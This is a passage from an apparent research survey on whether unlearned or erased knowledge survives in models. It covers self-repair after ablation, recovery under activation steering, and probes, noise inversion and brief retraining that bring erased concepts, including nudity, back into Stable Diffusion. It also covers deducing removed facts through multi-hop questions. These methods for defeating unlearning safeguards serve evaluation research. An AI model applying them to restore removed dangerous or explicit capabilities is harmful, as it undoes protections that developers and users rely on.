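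Normalisation fits Ahmad and colleagues' results less well. In their audit, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%. But swapping a signal for its opposite doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that rescaling does occur when a researcher deletes a component. Their single explanation therefore can't account for everything that earlier studies measured as self-repair.

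The backup name movers fall in between. Ahmad and colleagues tested the ten heads in the GPT-2 small circuit that come after the two name movers they altered. Seven followed the rule, all as counterweights. The steepest slope by far, $-0.89$, was in a head already known to suppress whatever name the model is about to predict. The documented backups had slopes between $-0.13$ and nearly zero, and two of the seven backups showed no measurable response. When Gong and colleagues removed three name movers completely, the backups' contribution tripled. But those backups were already active before the ablation and contributed more as more name movers were removed, which looks more like a gradual response than a switch.

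Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the sources of repair on the same kind of sentence. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the name caused 0.97 logits of repair. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression by dedicated suppressor heads, 0.51 from changes in all the other heads and MLPs, and most of the rest from normalisation. The 0.51 may include the effect of some anti-erasure neurons, so it may not all come from backups taking over.

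They then did similar amounts of damage to six Pythia models, which had all trained on the same data in the same order, and froze the backup heads to see what difference they made:

| Model size | Logits removed | Fall in margin | Fall with backup heads frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 |
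| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

A negative fall means the margin rose. The three smaller models made up for slightly more than all of the damage, while the three larger ones lost more than half of what the ablation removed. Freezing the backup heads increased the damage at every size, so these heads help. The smaller models had more suppression to release. These results come from one narrow task and may not hold for stored facts.

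### Recovery after the model has gone wrong

The recovery described so far happens while the network is producing one token. A model can also recover over many tokens, because each new pass takes in the text the model has already written, including its mistakes.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied this with activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. They gave five models 38 requests for explanations of everyday or mathematical topics. While a model answered, they boosted a feature unrelated to the request, keeping the boost on for every token and setting its strength so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started again, and scored each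 attempt.

In one example, researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and gave a passable explanation of probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, though the second still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends.

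With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and in 3.8% of answers its last attempt was better than its first. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, restarted in at most 1.2% of answers and improved in under 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 trials. When the steering direction was chosen using Wikipedia text instead, the large model's improvement rate was similar, at 3.6%.

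The experiment can't show that larger models are better at noticing interference, because the models differ in training and design as well as size. McKenzie and colleagues also boosted the features at a relatively earlier layer in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the others. They counted only explicit restarts, so a model that drifted back to the subject without one was not counted.

In a control with steering switched off, the large model was given the beginning of one of its off-topic answers. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. In the matched test with steering still on, it restarted in 2% to 3% of cases and succeeded about half the time. The off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and the model doesn't need to detect the interference in its own activations.

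A further experiment tested how the model stayed on topic after a correction. With steering on and no helpful text to build on, continuations scored 8.7 on a separate relevance scale. Starting from a passage of ordinary on-topic text raised the score to 30.4, and starting from text that followed a real correction raised it to 54.5. Recent on-topic text thus accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The other half might come from the wording of the correction or from something internal to the model.

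Switching off 26 features associated with self-correction cut the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5%, while switching off random features of similar strength did not reduce successful corrections. Telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic had a larger effect, raising the restart rate to 31.7%. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but its corrections were no more likely to succeed.

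Steering distracts a model without removing knowledge, so Llama could still explain probability the whole time. The restarts still show that a test can miss a later answer if it stops after the first few sentences. Finding out whether written reasoning can recover knowledge that developers have tried to remove will take experiments on unlearned models.

### What survives an ablation

None of these experiments shows a model recovering a deleted fact. In the sentences about Mary and John, the answer is in the prompt. The name movers copy it, and when they are ablated, other heads copy it instead, so there was no stored fact to reconstruct. The Chinchilla experiments involved stored facts, but ablating one attention layer at the end of the prompt blocks one route to the output and leaves the weights everywhere else unchanged. If the model still predicts that Honus Wagner played baseball, the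 simplest explanation is that the association remained in those weights and reached the output by another route.

The information limit from the previous section also applies to an ablated network. A self-repair score doesn't show whether a correct answer came from residual knowledge, related facts, the prompt or a guess, and it may not reflect a change in any later component's output, as the normalisation example shows. To show that a network had reconstructed a deleted fact, a researcher would have to establish that the remaining weights no longer held the fact directly and then trace how the network inferred it from other information.

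Redundancy makes it hard for developers to remove knowledge by ablation, because ablating the components that matter most in the intact model can leave others that matter a great deal afterwards. Gong and colleagues' method suggests that developers could search again after each removal until they find no more important components. But each round risks damaging other abilities that use the same components, and no one has shown that the process works for a dangerous body of knowledge spread across a large model. Gupta and colleagues' results also suggest that developers can't use a small model to reliably predict how a large one will respond.

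A wrong answer after ablation isn't proof that the knowledge was removed either. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes research in which readings from a model's middle layers revealed facts the model had been told to keep secret. Information can be present in the residual stream without showing up in the final logits. An ablation near the end of the network could leave it there, still available to anyone who can read the activations or train the model further.

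## Does diffusion sampling bring back erased concepts?

Image generators allow a more direct test of whether iterative inference can recover removed knowledge, because researchers have trained concepts out of them and they take dozens of denoising steps to produce each picture. If churches have been erased from a model, it might draw an ordinary house when the prompt asks for a church. Either the model has lost the information it needs to draw churches, or it only avoids drawing them when the prompt contains the word.

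### From noise to picture

Most of the experiments use Stable Diffusion 1.4, an openly available generator. It works on a compressed version of the image called a latent, which has 16,384 numbers, and a decoder turns the finished latent into a picture. During training, the software takes the latent $z_0$ of a real image and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

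The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 (no noise) to nearly 0 (almost all noise) as $t$ rises. The network learns to predict $\epsilon$.

Generation goes the other way. At each step, the network's prediction $\epsilon_\theta$ gives an estimate of the finished latent:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Early estimates are poor, so the software doesn't jump straight to them. It mixes the estimate with slightly less noise than before and asks the network again:

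$$z_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta + \sigma_t\,\xi$$

Here $\xi$ is fresh random noise and $\sigma_t$ sets how much of it the software adds. If $\sigma_t$ is zero, sampling is deterministic, so the same starting noise and prompt always produce the same picture. If $\sigma_t$ is above zero, sampling is stochastic, so two runs from the same starting noise and prompt produce different pictures.

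The prompt acts through guidance. At every step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the software exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

A typical value for $s$ is 7.5.

### What erasure training controls

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), one of the most widely tested erasure methods, turns guidance against the concept. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta_0$, and trains the new model so that its prediction for a prompt naming the concept matches

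$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c) - \epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. After perfect training, the word "church" pushes the image away from churches. But with an empty prompt, the two predictions in the guidance formula are the same and nothing pushes the image anywhere. The ESD loss has no term for that case, so empty-prompt behaviour changes only as a side effect of changes to shared weights.

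Each training step also compares a single noise prediction, for a latent at one noise level, with its target. It doesn't check the finished picture. In a real run, each of 50 predictions helps determine the next input, so small errors can add up. Added noise or an unusual starting point can also produce latents that were rare in training, where the network may still predict much the same noise as it did before erasure.

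*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) describes two things an erasure method might do. It might interfere with guidance, so that the model avoids the concept but could still generate it, or it might destroy the concept, making images of it unlikely under any conditions. A destroyed concept should not reappear even when the sampling path changes.

### Seven methods and seven probes

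Lu and colleagues applied seven erasure methods to 13 concepts: ten objects, such as a church, a golf ball and a tench (a fish), and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the image, while ESD-u retrains more of the denoising network. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) calculates new cross-attention weights with a formula, so that the concept's name maps to something else. RECE repeats this kind of edit, each time searching for text vectors that would still bring the concept back. STEREO also searches for such inputs, then trains the model against them. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. Gradient ascent (GA) works as it does in language models.

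The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier's top label was the erased concept. The last row instead covers concepts the model was supposed to keep.

| Test | Unedited | GA | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | Task vector | STEREO | RECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | – | 0.6 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Learned token | – | 0.6 | 71.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 6.2 | 6.3 | 58.2 |
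| Adversarial prompt | – | 6.5 | 26.8 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 10.3 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| Inpainting | 77.7 | 61.7 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 66.8 | 63.8 | 68.2 |
| Finishing after 5 of 50 steps | 78.0 | 1.1 | 42.7 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 36.5 |
| Finishing after 10 of 50 steps | 78.0 | 3.2 | 62.1 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 6.1 | 21.2 | 45.4 |
| Added noise, best of 24 | – | 2.7 | 21.9 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 13.0 |
| Unrelated concepts | – | 52.2 | 75.0 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 60.4 | 52.8 | 71.7 |

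The learned token comes from textual inversion, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the vector for a made-up word until prompts using it reproduce 100 example images. The adversarial prompts come from UnlearnDiffAtk, which searches for extra words that bring the concept back. For inpainting, the researchers blanked out the middle of a picture of the concept and had the erased model fill it in. In the finishing tests, the original model did the first 5 or 10 denoising steps and the erased model did the rest.

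All seven methods appear to work on ordinary prompts, but which ones still suppress the concept depends on the probe. RECE resists adversarial prompts fairly well (7.2%) but not a learned token (58.2%). STEREO never shows the concept on ordinary prompts but shows it in 21.2% of images when it takes over after ten steps. UCE rises from 4.4% to 62.1%, about four fifths of the unedited model's score.

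### What the probes supply

The last two figures are the most striking, but they are at least partly outside recovery, as described earlier, because the half-finished image carries information from the original model. After 10 of 50 steps, the latent is still about 96% noise by variance on Stable Diffusion's usual schedule, but the original model has already used its knowledge of churches to move it towards one. A model that had never trained on churches might also turn a faint outline of walls and a steeple into something the classifier labels as a church. Lu and colleagues had no such model for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the 62.1% came from the latent and how much from the weights.

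The inpainting percentages are even less informative. The mask was 225 pixels square in a picture 512 pixels square, so it hid only 19% of the image, and the classifier could use the rest. Many pictures of a garbage truck would still be recognisable with a blank square in the middle. That explains how GA can score 61.7% here even though the researchers saw little or no meaningful inpainting from it. They also used CLIP, a model that scores how well images and text match, to compare the masked area alone with the concept's name. These scores separate the methods better. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, GA 24.8 and STEREO 22.7.

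The noise probe adds extra noise after each denoising step. For each prompt, the researchers tried 24 combinations of settings, and CLIP picked the image that best matched the erased concept. Picking the best of many attempts raises the score by itself, because a 1% chance of success per independent attempt becomes about a 21% chance of at least one success in 24 attempts. ESD-u's rate on ordinary prompts was 1.0%, so much of its 27.7% under the noise probe could be due to selection.

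Lu and colleagues' comparison of standard samplers is more useful. With deterministic sampling, the erased concepts appeared close to 0% of the time. Switching to an ordinary stochastic sampler raised the rate to 13.0% for ESD-u, 20.4% for ESD-x and 16.9% for UCE. Fresh noise adds no information, so the information needed to produce the concepts must have come from the weights or the prompt. A model that can still draw cathedrals might use that knowledge to produce a church, so the result doesn't prove that the original knowledge of churches survived. But it is the best evidence in the study that the sampling path itself can bring a concept back, even with a sampler that people already use.

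Lu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that noise can recover an erased concept. It assumes that some latents still produce a weak signal for the concept, then shows that random noise has a chance of reaching them. The argument therefore explains how residual knowledge could surface, but doesn't establish that any exists. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether adding denoising steps increases recovery, since their probes changed the input, the starting point or the noise.

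### What gradient ascent's low scores imply

GA's scores help interpret the other methods' scores. A learned token carries information from 100 pictures of the concept, but GA's rate with one was no higher than its 0.6% on ordinary prompts. A half-finished image raised the rate only to 3.2%. So these aids don't bring a concept back by themselves, and UCE's 71.2% with a learned token must depend partly on something in its weights, even if that is only a general ability to draw.

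GA may have damaged the models' general ability to draw. The GA models drew unrelated concepts correctly only 52.2% of the time, compared with 75.0% for UCE, even though Lu and colleagues limited the training to 60 steps, or 10 for two of the concepts, to avoid damage. A model that draws everything worse will also draw churches worse, so GA's low scores can't show that it removed churches specifically. But general damage doesn't fully explain those scores, because STEREO harmed unrelated concepts almost as much (52.8%) and still reached 21.2% after ten steps, compared with 3.2% for GA.

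The replacement images offer some independent support for the idea of destruction. As GA and the task vector method erased a concept more strongly, their outputs tended to settle on one consistent substitute, while ESD's outputs became more varied, like images generated without a prompt. But Lu and colleagues acknowledge that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute. They also show a church that reappeared in the GA and STEREO models under added noise after both text attacks had failed. Low average scores therefore don't rule out recovery in individual cases.

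### Running the sampler backwards

Inversion supplies much more outside information. It takes a finished picture of the erased concept, works backwards to a starting noise that would produce it, and then runs the erased model forward from there. Rearranging the deterministic sampling rule gives

$$z_t = a_t\,z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t)$$

where $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend only on the noise schedule. The difficulty is that $z_t$ appears on both sides. Standard inversion gets round this by using the network's prediction at $z_{t-1}$ instead, which introduces a small error at each step.

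In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) inverted images of six concepts through models from nine erasure methods. For churches, every erased model rebuilt the images well enough for a detector to find the concept in 96% of them, the same rate as for the unedited model. Image quality was also nearly the same, at 28.71 to 28.76 decibels for the erased models and 28.71 for the unedited one. The researchers counted 25 or more as high quality. For tench, all eight models scored 31.41 decibels.

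Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the erased concepts persist. An equally good explanation is that the test result hardly depends on what information the weights hold about the concept. The starting noise has as many numbers as the image latent, so it has enough room to encode the whole picture. The paper also counts anything the model can generate as memory, including images it can produce by generalising, so a model never trained on images of churches could still count as having a memory of one.

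The researchers tried to exclude cheating by requiring the starting noise to be likely, meaning that the sampler might plausibly have drawn it by chance. For a standard normal distribution in $k$ dimensions, however,

$$-\log p(z) = \frac{k}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2$$

so the likelihood depends only on the length of the vector. A vector that encodes a photograph passes if it is about as long as real noise. Rusanovsky and colleagues noticed a related oddity: the most likely vector of all, with every entry zero, gives a poor image.

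Working from unrelated photographs, they also found at least ten well-separated noise vectors that could serve as starting points for each query image. An erasure method that blocked one of them would leave the others usable.

Another of their checks shows that inversion has limits. They cut a church picture into small patches, shuffled them, and put the scrambled image through a model that had unlearned churches. The copy scored only 15 decibels, compared with about 26 for the intact picture. This shows that the network needs an image with natural structure, but it doesn't show that the network needs to know about churches.

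### An untrained network remembers Taylor Swift

In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made inversion more accurate. At each of 50 steps, they used 25 rounds of optimisation to adjust $z_t$ until the two sides of the equation agreed. They used an empty prompt throughout, which avoids the erased link between word and image. This brought tench back in 68% to 78% of cases across five erasure methods. On STEREO, it succeeded in 72% of cases, compared with at most 2% for the text-based attacks. They say this proves that visual knowledge persists.

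The same group's follow-up, *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), weakens that proof. The researchers ran the original method on an untrained denoising network with random weights, and a celebrity detector recognised Taylor Swift in 88% of the resulting images.

In the extreme case, this can happen with a network that always predicts zero noise. The last term of the inversion equation is then zero, so inversion only scales the image latent down a little at each step. Sampling scales it back up by the same factors. The image comes back because the supposed noise was a faint copy of it, although the network contains no knowledge of the image.

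A faint copy is too short, so length can expose this trick. For a properly noised latent with $D$ numbers, the expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_t\rVert^2 = \bar\alpha_t\,\lVert z_0\rVert^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D$$

TINA+ penalises any latent whose squared length falls more than ten standard deviations below this value. It also skips the first tenth of the backward path, where the calculation is unstable, by adding random noise to the picture. The table shows how often each version recovered Van Gogh's style.

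| Network | TINA | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 60% | 0% |
| Erased with ESD | 70% | 60% |
| Erased with AdvUnlearn | 70% | 68% |
| Erased with STEREO | 44% | 46% |

With the original method, an untrained network did better than the STEREO model, so TINA's success rates alone did not show that a model had retained the erased concept. With the length penalty, the untrained network failed completely, while the erased models still succeeded. On models erased with STEREO, TINA+ also recovered Taylor Swift in 94% of cases, Adam Lambert in 64% and Elon Musk in 46%, while five text-based attacks recovered none of them. On PixArt, a generator with a different design, TINA+ restored parachutes in 42 of 50 cases.

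This control shows that rebuilding a picture now requires trained weights rather than random ones, but not that the network must have learned the particular concept. A generator trained on millions of other people's faces might rebuild a photograph of Taylor Swift perfectly well. Comparing the results with those from a model retrained without the concept would settle this. An easier check would be to invert photographs of people who became famous only after the model was trained. If the model rebuilt them just as well, the test would be measuring its general ability to rebuild faces. Asking the model for new pictures of the concept would also help, since inversion mostly returns the picture it was given.

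Xiang and colleagues offer some evidence from the erased models' activations. These form separate groups for tench, churches, parachutes and garbage trucks, although the starting noises for the four subjects look alike when plotted. However, each noise determines a particular picture, so the activations could group by subject because the pictures differ.

Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) state more openly, in *M-ErasureBench*, that the inverted latent itself preserves information about the concept. They tested ESD, UCE and Receler on ten everyday classes, such as airplanes and dogs. An object detector found the erased class in 15.0% to 26.5% of images generated from text prompts, and in 92.9% to 94.9% of those generated after inversion with an empty prompt. Naming the class in the prompt after inversion lowered the rate, but it stayed above 50%. The training against the word therefore still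 had some effect, but not enough to override the information in the latent.

### Bringing a concept back by retraining

Inversion changes the input to an erased model, while a little further training changes its weights, so the information limit on inference no longer applies. Liu and Zhang (2025) tried such training in *Erased or Dormant?* on ESD and UCE models from which they had removed ten objects. One attack trained for 500 steps with DreamBooth, which teaches a generator a new subject from a few pictures. The other ran the ESD procedure in reverse for about 200 steps. In a timed example, both took under seven minutes on a single graphics card.

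| Erasure method | Before erasure | After erasure | After reversed ESD | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9% | 0.5% | 76.7% | 47.0% |
| UCE | 74.9% | 11.2% | 48.8% | 58.3% |

The figures are average recognition rates. The 76.7% looks like a complete return of dormant knowledge, but it depends on where the training target came from. The reversed attack trains the erased model towards

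$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c^*) + \gamma\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

where $c^*$ is a broader prompt, such as "a photo of a building" for a church. Liu and Zhang write the erased model's weights as $\theta'$, but the weights in this target as plain $\theta$. If $\theta$ means the original model, the attack copies the concept back from a model that never lost it. Elsewhere they describe the signal as coming from within the erased model. That would be hard to square with the result, because in a well-trained ESD model the bracket points away from the concept, and amplifying it should make matters worse.

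DreamBooth has a simpler problem, because it is designed to teach models things they don't know, such as what someone's dog looks like. Its scores for artistic styles suggest that it was teaching here too. The CLIP score for Caravaggio was 0.226 in the original model, 0.099 after ESD and 0.971 after DreamBooth, over four times the original. Recovering old knowledge probably wouldn't raise the score so far above its original value. Liu and Zhang did not retrain a model that had never known the concepts, so we don't know how much these pictures could teach from scratch.

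In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) put models from many erasure methods through the same procedure, which provides a partial control. They invert a few images of the concept through the erased model, blend the resulting latents to make more examples, and train a small set of add-on weights. The task was to restore nudity, measured on a standard set of prompts. The last column scores general image quality before this retraining. Lower is better, and the original model scored 17.0.

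| Erasure method | Before retraining | After retraining | General image score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 54.9% | 81.0% | 17.5 |
| ESD | 20.4% | 68.3% | 18.1 |
| UCE | 21.8% | 36.6% | 17.1 |
| MACE | 9.2% | 24.7% | 18.1 |
| SalUn | 1.4% | 9.2% | 33.5 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% | 7.0% | 233 |
| Scissorhands | 0.0% | 0.0% | 129 |

ESD and UCE began at almost the same rate and had similar image quality, yet ESD gained 48 points and UCE 15. If the new examples explained all of the recovery, the models should have ended up closer together, so the difference must come from the weights that erasure left behind. Polowczyk and colleagues call quick recovery a sign of short-term forgetting and slow recovery a sign of long-term forgetting. But the two methods that resisted best had badly damaged the generator. The researchers note that EraseDiff kept producing a clothed person whatever the prompt, so its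 forgetting was hardly selective. MACE is a better example of resistance because it did little damage and its rate was only 24.7% after retraining.

### Controlling the whole path

An erasure method could train on complete sampling runs instead of single predictions. Developers would start the model from pure noise, half-finished images and empty prompts, add randomness along the way, and penalise the model whenever the concept appeared in the final picture. The training goal would then match what users see. This would take far more compute, since each training example would need around 50 passes through the network instead of a few. The model could also still learn to avoid the concept over more of the sampling path without losing its knowledge of it.

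STEREO searches more broadly for inputs that bring a concept back and trains against them. This limited recovery to 1.1% on the noise probe and 3.2% on completion after five steps, but the completion rate rose to 21.2% when the original model ran five more steps.

Weng and colleagues tested IRECE, a way of intervening in the sampling path that needs less computation and does not change the weights. About a fifth of the way through sampling, it uses the network's attention maps to locate the part of the latent linked to the concept and replaces it with fresh noise. The erased model then continues sampling. In some settings the maps come from the original model, so the defence requires keeping a copy that can still generate the concept. After inversion with an empty prompt, IRECE cut the rate at which the concept reappeared from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from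 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE.

IRECE changes no weights, so it isn't unlearning, but its results help explain the inversion scores. If the airplane had been coming from the erased model's weights, the model could have redrawn it in the gap, guided by the surrounding sky. In roughly half the cases it didn't, which suggests that the airplane had been in the latent.

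## Can a removed fact be deduced from facts that were kept?

If developers remove one fact from a language model but leave in other facts that imply it, the model, or someone questioning it, may be able to deduce the removed fact. In the 16-city example, the kept facts only narrowed down the possibilities for a removed birthplace. With family relationships, two kept facts can be enough to deduce a removed one.

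### Facts, rules and closure

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, gave the problem a formal definition. They write a fact as two objects joined by a relation. For example, (Camila Flores, husband, Xavier Ross) means that Camila's husband is Xavier. A knowledge base $\mathcal{K}$ is a set of such facts. A rule says that certain facts together imply another:

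$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y)$$

Under this rule, if Camila's husband is Xavier and Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier, then Wyatt is Camila's child. In a real family, she might be his stepmother. Another rule, as printed in the paper, would make a man the child of his wife's parents. So "deducible" here means deducible under the dataset's rules, which allow some conclusions that don't logically follow.

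The deductive closure $\Omega(\mathcal{K}, \mathcal{R})$ is everything that follows from the knowledge base $\mathcal{K}$ under a set of rules $\mathcal{R}$. One finds it by applying the rules to the known facts, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears.

If $U$ is the set of facts that an unlearning method has removed, the method has deeply unlearned a target fact $k$ when

$$k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K} \setminus U, \mathcal{R})$$

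A fact is fully removed only if it can't be deduced from the facts that are left. Wu and colleagues call unlearning superficial when the target fact is gone but still follows from facts the model kept.

### Measuring how much has gone

Deleting the whole knowledge base would pass this test, so the definition needs a limit. A minimal deep unlearning set $U^*$ is a set of facts whose removal makes the target impossible to deduce, with nothing in it to spare: put any of its facts back and the target follows again. There may be several such sets. Recall is the share of a minimal set that a method removed, for whichever set gives the best score:

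$$\text{Recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Accuracy is the share of the facts outside that set that the model still knows.

If a knowledge base contains only the three facts about Camila, Xavier and Wyatt and the rule above, and the target is that Camila's child is Wyatt, there are two minimal sets. One contains the target and the fact about Wyatt's father, and the other contains the target and the fact about Camila's husband.

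| Facts removed | Recall | Accuracy | Can the target be deduced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 1/2 | 1 | Yes |
| Target and Wyatt's father | 1 | 1 | No |
| All three | 1 | 0 | No |

Even the ideal result in the middle row removes the name of Wyatt's father, which nobody asked the developers to remove. A user with a legitimate question about him now gets no answer. The developers could have removed Camila's marriage instead, but the definition gives no reason to prefer one removal over the other.

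Any set of removals that blocks every deduction contains at least one minimal set, so its recall is exactly 1. If recall is any lower, the target still follows from what the model knows, so a recall of 0.8 does not mean 80% protection.

### One fact out of 700

Wu and colleagues built a dataset, EDU-RELAT, that later papers call Eval-DU. It has 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 fictitious people, with 48 rules for deducing one relationship from another. They trained four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on it, then tried to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time, starting over for each one.

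The problem is harder in the dataset than in the three-fact example because a target can be deduced in several ways. "Wyatt's mother is Camila" implies the target by itself. The target also follows from two facts together, that someone is Wyatt's brother and that Camila is that brother's mother. Blocking every deduction of one target can require removing more than ten other facts. Finding the best-matching minimal set is computationally hard in general, so the researchers generated a sample of minimal sets by random search and scored each method against the closest one. True recall could therefore be somewhat higher than they report.

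They used GA, NPO, task vectors and a method named after the paper *Who's Harry Potter*. This last method adjusts token probabilities using a copy of the model overtrained on the target. All four have a setting that controls the trade-off between forgetting and damage. The table shows the share of the other facts that survived once recall reached at least 0.8.

| Model | GA | NPO | Task vector | Who's Harry Potter |
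|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| Phi-1.5 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

The best result, 0.77, means losing roughly 160 unrelated facts to remove one target fact, and at that recall the target may still be deducible. Superficial unlearning did much less damage, since GA could stop a model from stating the target fact without much loss of other knowledge.

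The losses fell mostly on facts of the same kind as the removed one. On the two Llama models, GA kept over 80% of the biographical facts at this level of recall but only about 60% of the family relationships. The larger models generally did better. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because larger models understand how facts are connected, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

### Who does the deducing?

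In this test, the researchers ask an unlearned model about each fact separately and record which ones it retains. A program, rather than the model, then applies the rules. The result shows what someone could work out after extracting the facts from the model, but not whether the model would make the connection when asked about Camila's children.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, replaced the program with a stronger language model that acted as a judge. They represented the facts remaining in the unlearned model as a graph and scored the model's confidence in each one. The judge used the relevant part of the graph to decide whether the target fact could still be inferred. The researchers found that existing evaluations tend to overestimate how well unlearning has worked.

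A judge can handle incomplete or uncertain evidence that fixed rules can't, but its own knowledge can bias it. If the facts concern a famous person, the judge may already have the answer and overrate the evidence. Wei and colleagues calibrated their judges against human evaluations, which should catch obvious cases. Using invented people is a more complete safeguard, since the judge has no prior knowledge of them.

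The appropriate test depends on whom the developers are worried about. An attacker can collect facts from the unlearned model and reason from them using a better model or pen and paper, so the judge's verdict matters. For an ordinary user who asks one question, the relevant test is whether the unlearned model makes the inference itself.

### Asking the unlearned model

Multi-hop questions test the unlearned model directly. Each one requires several facts in sequence, such as someone's country of citizenship and then the continent that country is in. Many of these tests use MQuAKE, a collection of multi-hop questions based on Wikidata. Its original purpose was to check whether giving a model a new fact also changes the answers that depend on that fact.

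*Breaking Chains* (2024) adapted MQuAKE to unlearning by removing single facts from Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-Mini, then asking multi-hop questions that relied on those facts. Most of the questions depended on only one removed fact, so the other facts in the chain were still available.

In Camila's case, the kept facts imply the removed one. The problem is different when the removed fact is a link in the chain, because the kept facts may not lead to the answer without it. *The Unlearning Mirage* (Shah, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has unlearned Stephen King. When asked who wrote *The Shining*, it responds that it doesn't know, but it names King when asked who wrote the book whose protagonist is Jack Torrance. Knowing which book Torrance appears in doesn't reveal the author's name, so the model must have kept some knowledge of King. It might even have gone straight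 from Torrance to King without identifying the book.

Shah and colleagues generate their questions from the model being tested. Before unlearning, they ask it about a person, break its answers into facts, and ask about each new name that comes up. Three rounds produced a graph averaging about 140 items per person. They then write multi-hop questions, which follow paths through the graph. They keep only those the original model could answer, so a failure to answer after unlearning can't be explained by knowledge the model never had. Across 12 methods, the multi-hop questions exposed unlearning failures that fixed test sets had missed.

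Shah and colleagues also examined the models' activations. The models usually processed direct questions through a dominant pathway, which unlearning tended to disrupt, but often processed multi-hop questions through other pathways that unlearning had left intact. Similarly, when researchers ablated the main heads in GPT-2 small, the backup heads took over their function.

### Six ways to ask

In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to turn facts from MQuAKE and the Harry Potter books into questions. The questions covered six logical structures, not only simple chains, and did not name the fact that links the steps. For example, a question might ask on which continent Louis Joseph held citizenship, without mentioning France. A separate model broke each question into its parts to check that it depended on the intended facts.

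They score forgetting as

$$\text{FQ} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after unlearning}}{\text{accuracy before unlearning}}$$

The table gives this score, in per cent, for models unlearned with NPO. Higher means more forgotten.

| What the question requires | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling the fact directly | 71.9 | 28.4 | 58.9 |
| Following a chain of facts | 60.6 | 25.3 | 65.9 |
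| Applying a general rule to a case | 63.0 | 27.5 | 55.0 |
| Recognising another name for the same thing | 59.9 | 24.1 | 50.0 |
| Finding what meets several conditions | 44.3 | 33.2 | 66.1 |
| Eliminating the alternatives | 31.4 | 4.7 | 15.9 |
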